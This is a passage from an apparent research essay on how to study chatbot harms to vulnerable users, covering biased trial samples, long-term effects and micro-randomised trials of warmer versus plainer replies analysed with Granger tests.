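The people most at risk may never enter a trial. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users and found 1,250 who met their conditions, one of which was a willingness to give up AI for $40 a week. That condition excluded anyone too attached to a chatbot to accept the offer. The sample is reasonable for a study of ordinary users but nearly useless for learning about someone who talks to a companion chatbot until four in the morning. Logs tend to over-represent people at risk, at least when people donate them because something went wrong.

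Researchers could partly close this gap by recruiting people who have already had a delusional episode involving a chatbot and, with their doctors' agreement, randomly giving half of them extra safeguards, such as a version that ends long night-time sessions or alerts a person they trust. Everyone would keep at least the protection they have now. If the safeguards reduced relapses, the trial would provide evidence about the chatbot's role and identify a useful treatment. Relapses are common enough that a few hundred participants might be sufficient.

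No trial described here had people use an assigned chatbot for more than four weeks, and people have been using ChatGPT for four years. In Zhao and colleagues' data, people with older accounts benefited more from stopping. This might mean that effects build up slowly, but early adopters differ from later ones in many other ways. A company could keep a small random group on a plainer version for a year, but the longer it did so, the more people would quit or switch to a competitor, and the harder it would be to justify withholding a version that turned out to be better.

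A trial that compares whole versions of a chatbot also can't show which replies caused the harm. Kirk and colleagues found that warm versions increased attachment, but each participant read hundreds of sentences in which jokes, claims to have feelings and questions about the user's day were mixed together. Logs do record what each reply contained. A micro-randomised trial, a design used in medical research, keeps this detail and randomises at many separate moments for each person. For example, a chatbot could write two acceptable drafts of a reply, one warmer and one plainer, and choose at random which to send.

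The analyst could then run an almost ordinary Granger test, with the coin toss in place of the tone score. The toss is independent of the user's mood, so its coefficient estimates the effect of sending the warmer draft. With 1,000 people and 20 coin tosses each, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.04 standard deviations on the next message. Similarity between messages from the same person would reduce precision only slightly, because each reply is decided by a new toss.

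This design would measure small, quick effects of replies that a company is willing to send anyway. It could not measure the effects of a reply that endorses a delusion, because nobody should assign such replies at random. It would also be poorly suited to studying a person's loneliness after a year, which depends on far more than the next message. Researchers will still have to rely largely on logs to study the severe and slow harms that prompted the use of Granger tests.
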